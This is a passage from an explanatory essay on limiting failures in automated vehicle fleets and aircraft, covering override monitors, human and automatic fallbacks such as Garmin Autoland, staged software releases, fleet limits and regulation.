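In Sha's Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the vehicle while a simple one, which engineers verify separately, is on standby. A state is recoverable if the simple controller could take over and keep the vehicle safe from then on. At fixed intervals, a monitor checks whether the vehicle could leave the recoverable states before the next check. If it could, the monitor immediately switches control to the simple controller.

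For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller might only apply the brakes. The complex controller may then stay in charge as long as

*d* > *v*Δ*t* + ½*a*Δ*t*² + (*v* + *a*Δ*t*)²/(2*b*)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the car's speed, Δ*t* is the time between checks, *a* is the hardest the car can accelerate and *b* is how hard it can brake. The first two terms give the distance the car would cover before the next check if the complex controller did the worst possible thing and accelerated. The last term is the braking distance from the resulting speed. The table assumes a speed of 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s².

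| Road | Braking (*b*) | Time between checks (Δ*t*) | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 0.1 seconds | 18 metres |
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 0.5 seconds | 26 metres |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 0.1 seconds | 35 metres |

This rule works whatever caused the complex controller's mistake. A monitor in every car could therefore make a fault shared by the whole fleet harmless before anybody discovers it.

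The monitor's weakness is that it depends on engineers' assumptions. If they assume a dry road, it will act 17 metres too late on a wet one. If they always assume a wet road, it will brake for obstacles that the complex controller was about to avoid, and another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it depends on the same sensors and software as the complex controller, one error can make both fail, much as the broken wire at Yokohama also disabled the protection against backward movement. A monitor that checked only the road ahead would not have stopped the Cruise robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian.

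An override can also cause accidents, as MCAS did when it overruled the Boeing 737 MAX's pilots because of false data from one sensor. A monitor that can overrule a controller needs more reliable data than that controller has.

Choosing what the simple controller should do is harder still. Braking is easy to verify, but it is the wrong response on a level crossing. An aircraft's simple controller would have to fly to a runway and land, which is a complex task. In general, a simpler fallback is easier to prove correct but safe in fewer situations. A fallback that is right for each vehicle can also be wrong for the fleet as a whole, as the Wuhan stoppage showed.

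### A person in reserve

The traditional fallback is a person who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial control rooms, explained why this works badly. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts nobody could work out how to automate.

The tasks that automation leaves to people are usually the hardest, and automation removes the practice that would prepare someone for them. Physical skills fade without use. Even a highly motivated person can watch for a very rare event for only about half an hour. Making people write down the readings does not help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

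Taking over also requires knowledge of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm doesn't have that time. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it until it could no longer be controlled.

Simulators can maintain some of these skills, but they can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to act.

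A reserve operator can help only if there is enough time to act. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In the Cruise accident, remote staff had no time to prevent the first impact, but could have prevented the dragging if the car had waited for them. Remote staff are most useful when the vehicle can safely wait for their answer, but that answer can be wrong, as it was with the school bus in Austin.

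### Europe's study of a pilot flying alone

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise phase of long flights while the other sleeps. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined this idea for EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, using interviews, a survey and experiments in airliner simulators. They concluded that nobody can currently show that it is as safe as keeping two pilots on duty.

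One problem is noticing that the lone pilot has fallen ill. A simulation study suggested that a fellow pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice. A second pilot can see sweating or strange behaviour and ask questions, and Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that does this as well. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

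The sleeping pilot is also a poor backup just after waking, because people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes. In one set of simulator tests, most participants found it hard to follow the procedure, which kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed recovery period. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask in that time.

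Even a healthy, wide-awake pilot makes mistakes that a colleague would catch. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone selected the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

The report shows a lack of evidence that single-pilot operation is safe more than proof that it is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add, and one small experiment found no effect of sleepiness on how crews handled an engine fire. AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that EASA had concluded it would need more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operation of large airliners.

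Much of this evidence concerns the weaknesses of relying on one person, such as the risk that the pilot falls asleep. An aircraft without pilots would not have those weaknesses, but its computer might also choose the wrong airport, and then something else would have to catch the mistake. Rutten and colleagues think software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision with current technology.

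### An automatic landing in reserve

The roles can also be reversed, with a person flying and a computer waiting to take over. A computer does not get bored or lose its skills while it waits. Garmin's Autoland, a system for light aircraft and small business jets, can choose an airport, fly there, announce the emergency by radio and land. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically.

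Autoland's first real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, the pilots put on their oxygen masks and Autoland engaged automatically. The system flew the plane to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

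On the way, the Autoland system broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated. They were conscious but chose not to switch it off, because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and they did not know why the cabin pressure had failed. Another reason was that they could not use only some of its functions and do the rest of the flying themselves. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA's statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

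The software was therefore wrong about the crew's condition, but landing was sensible whether or not they were conscious. A good fallback is appropriate even when the system has misdiagnosed the situation, which the Cruise robotaxi's response was not.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and the Colorado landing was still its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is encouraging, but statistically it rules out only a success rate below about 5%. The pilots were also ready to take over if the system malfunctioned. Controllers can clear the way for one aircraft that will land regardless of other traffic, but they could not do so for 50 at once.

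### Releasing software in stages

Companies can also limit failures by releasing updates to a fleet in stages, as Waymo did with its school-bus correction. Suppose an update has a fault that causes one incident per 1,000 days of driving by a single car, and the company needs five days after the first incident to withdraw it. If all 3,000 cars in a fleet had the update and drove every day, the fault would cause about 15 more incidents in those five days, and proportionally fewer if only some of the cars had it.

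| Cars updated first | Average time to first incident | Further incidents before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 days | 0.15 |
| 300 | 3.3 days | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 8 hours | 15 |

The first incident happens in every row of the table. A staged release helps because the fault then causes harm more slowly, while the company reacts as fast as before. However, the first stage has to last long enough for the fault to show. If the company watched 30 cars for only ten days, it would have a 26% chance of seeing an incident before it updated the other 2,970.

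Some faults would go undetected even in a long trial. Cars that received new software in July might not encounter a school bus until the school term began. A trial of 30 cars would not have revealed the San Francisco backlog, because remote staff could have responded to all of them almost immediately.

### Spare staff, fleet limits and automatic alerts

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the American government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The cheapest way to get spare staff is probably to borrow them from other cities. In the earlier example of a blackout, 60 staff looked after 1,000 cars, and each stop lasted 73 minutes. If five such cities shared their 300 staff, the four unaffected cities would need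 about 111 of them, leaving 189 for the blackout. Each stop would then last about 16 minutes.

That is a large improvement, although about 620 cars would still be stopped at any moment. Sharing staff would not help if the same failure hit all five cities, or if the cars had lost their connection. Staff hired only for disasters would also get too little practice, the problem Bainbridge described.

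Cummings and Koopman both think self-driving car companies should need additional permits once their fleets grow beyond a certain size. A regulator could, for example, let a company go from 500 to 1,000 cars in a city only after a drill in which it cleared 500 stopped cars within an hour. Such a limit would keep a stoppage to a size the city could handle. It would do less to contain a software fault that affected cars in 20 cities, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, limiting their number would also lead to more deaths.

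An automatic alert would hold other vehicles back after one crashes or disappears for an unknown reason. At Tolleson, an alert within a minute or two would have kept the second drone on the ground. A false alarm would only have delayed a few parcels.

The same rule would work badly for robotaxis if it stopped every car. At two million miles a week and about 5.6 reported crashes per million miles, Waymo's fleet would stop about 11 times a week, often because someone else had hit one of its cars. A better alert would route other cars around the crash site and leave them running elsewhere. If the fault then appeared in a second place, the company could suspend the software involved or stop driving on that type of road, though none of these measures would help if many cars failed at the same time.

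### What regulators require

As of late 2026, regulators require few of these measures directly. The European Union applies UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to assess and record how a software update affects a vehicle. A Chinese standard with similar aims took effect in January 2026. Neither limits how many vehicles may receive an update on the first day. The United States has no equivalent federal rule and relies mainly on recalls after a defect appears.

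Rules on staff are mostly local. Shanghai, for example, requires staff to reach an immobilised car within 15 minutes. After the San Francisco blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting standards for remote drivers. Cummings's proposal to make backup staff mandatory has not been adopted.

Regulators have set limits on vehicle numbers but have not tied them to a company's ability to handle a mass failure. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles limited approval to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles per type per year. China froze new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage, but only temporarily.

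A California law in force since July 2026 comes closest to a compulsory alert. Emergency officials can tell a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. However, an official has to send the message, and the cars have to be online to receive it. No known American, Chinese or European rule requires a company to hold back other vehicles automatically after one unexplained crash.

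China's coming national standard on safe stops may do more about mass stoppages, but a rule for how one car should stop does not limit how many cars can stop at once.

### Investigating a fleet as one system

Accident records usually describe one vehicle at a time. The NTSB has separate records for the two drones at Tolleson, even though the most important fact about the second strike is that it followed the first. Records of the San Francisco blackout list 1,593 stoppages that largely had one cause, and a register of crashes would include none of them.

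An investigation of the fleet would establish which other vehicles had the same software, maps or data, whether any of them had been in a similar situation, and how long the company took to respond. It would include incidents without a collision, such as cars driving past school buses. NHTSA already takes this approach to some extent. For example, it opened its school-bus investigation because of a single incident.

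Investigators can also rerun the recorded scene through the same program, which is impossible with a human driver. They can move the other car a metre closer or make the light a little worse to find out how close the rest of the fleet was to the same accident. They would have to repeat each run, since InterFuser crashed in only one of five attempts at the same merge. The results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and the recording does not include what the sensors missed.

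The main obstacle to investigating these failures is that the company usually holds the recordings. Tandon and colleagues note that the dragging in the Cruise accident was "initially not fully disclosed". Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that people who had collected data on designers' errors were also reluctant to publish them. Interaction failures are even harder to investigate, because the evidence may be split between two competitors. Regulators could require companies to store recordings in a common format and hand them over after any serious incident, including a mass stop in which nobody was hurt.

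Each of these remedies leaves some kinds of failure to the others.

| Remedy | Failures it can address | Failures it cannot address |
|---|---|---|
| Separately written programs that vote | Programming errors that only one version contains | Errors in a shared specification, and mistakes that most programmers make |
| Different programs in different vehicles | The spread of a repeated failure through the whole fleet | Loss of a network or server that all the vehicles use |
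| Override monitor | Dangerous commands, even from a fault in every vehicle | Hazards it cannot detect, and simultaneous stops that it causes itself |
| Person in reserve | Unfamiliar problems that leave time to think | Failures within seconds, or in many vehicles at once |
| Automatic landing in reserve | Loss of the pilot, or an emergency the crew prefers to leave to it | Faults in its own equipment, and many aircraft needing to land at once |
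| Staged release | Repeated failures from new software that appear quickly | Old faults, rare triggers, and problems that only a large fleet has |
| Spare remote staff | Backlogs of requests for help | Lost connections, and mistakes for which the vehicle does not ask for help |
| Limits on fleet size | The scale of a simultaneous failure in one city | The first crash, and faults spread across many cities |
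| Alert after one strike | The second and later crashes of a repeated failure | The first crash, and simultaneous failures |
| Investigation of the whole fleet | Repeated failures that look like separate accidents, and interaction failures if both companies share data | The first accident of any kind |
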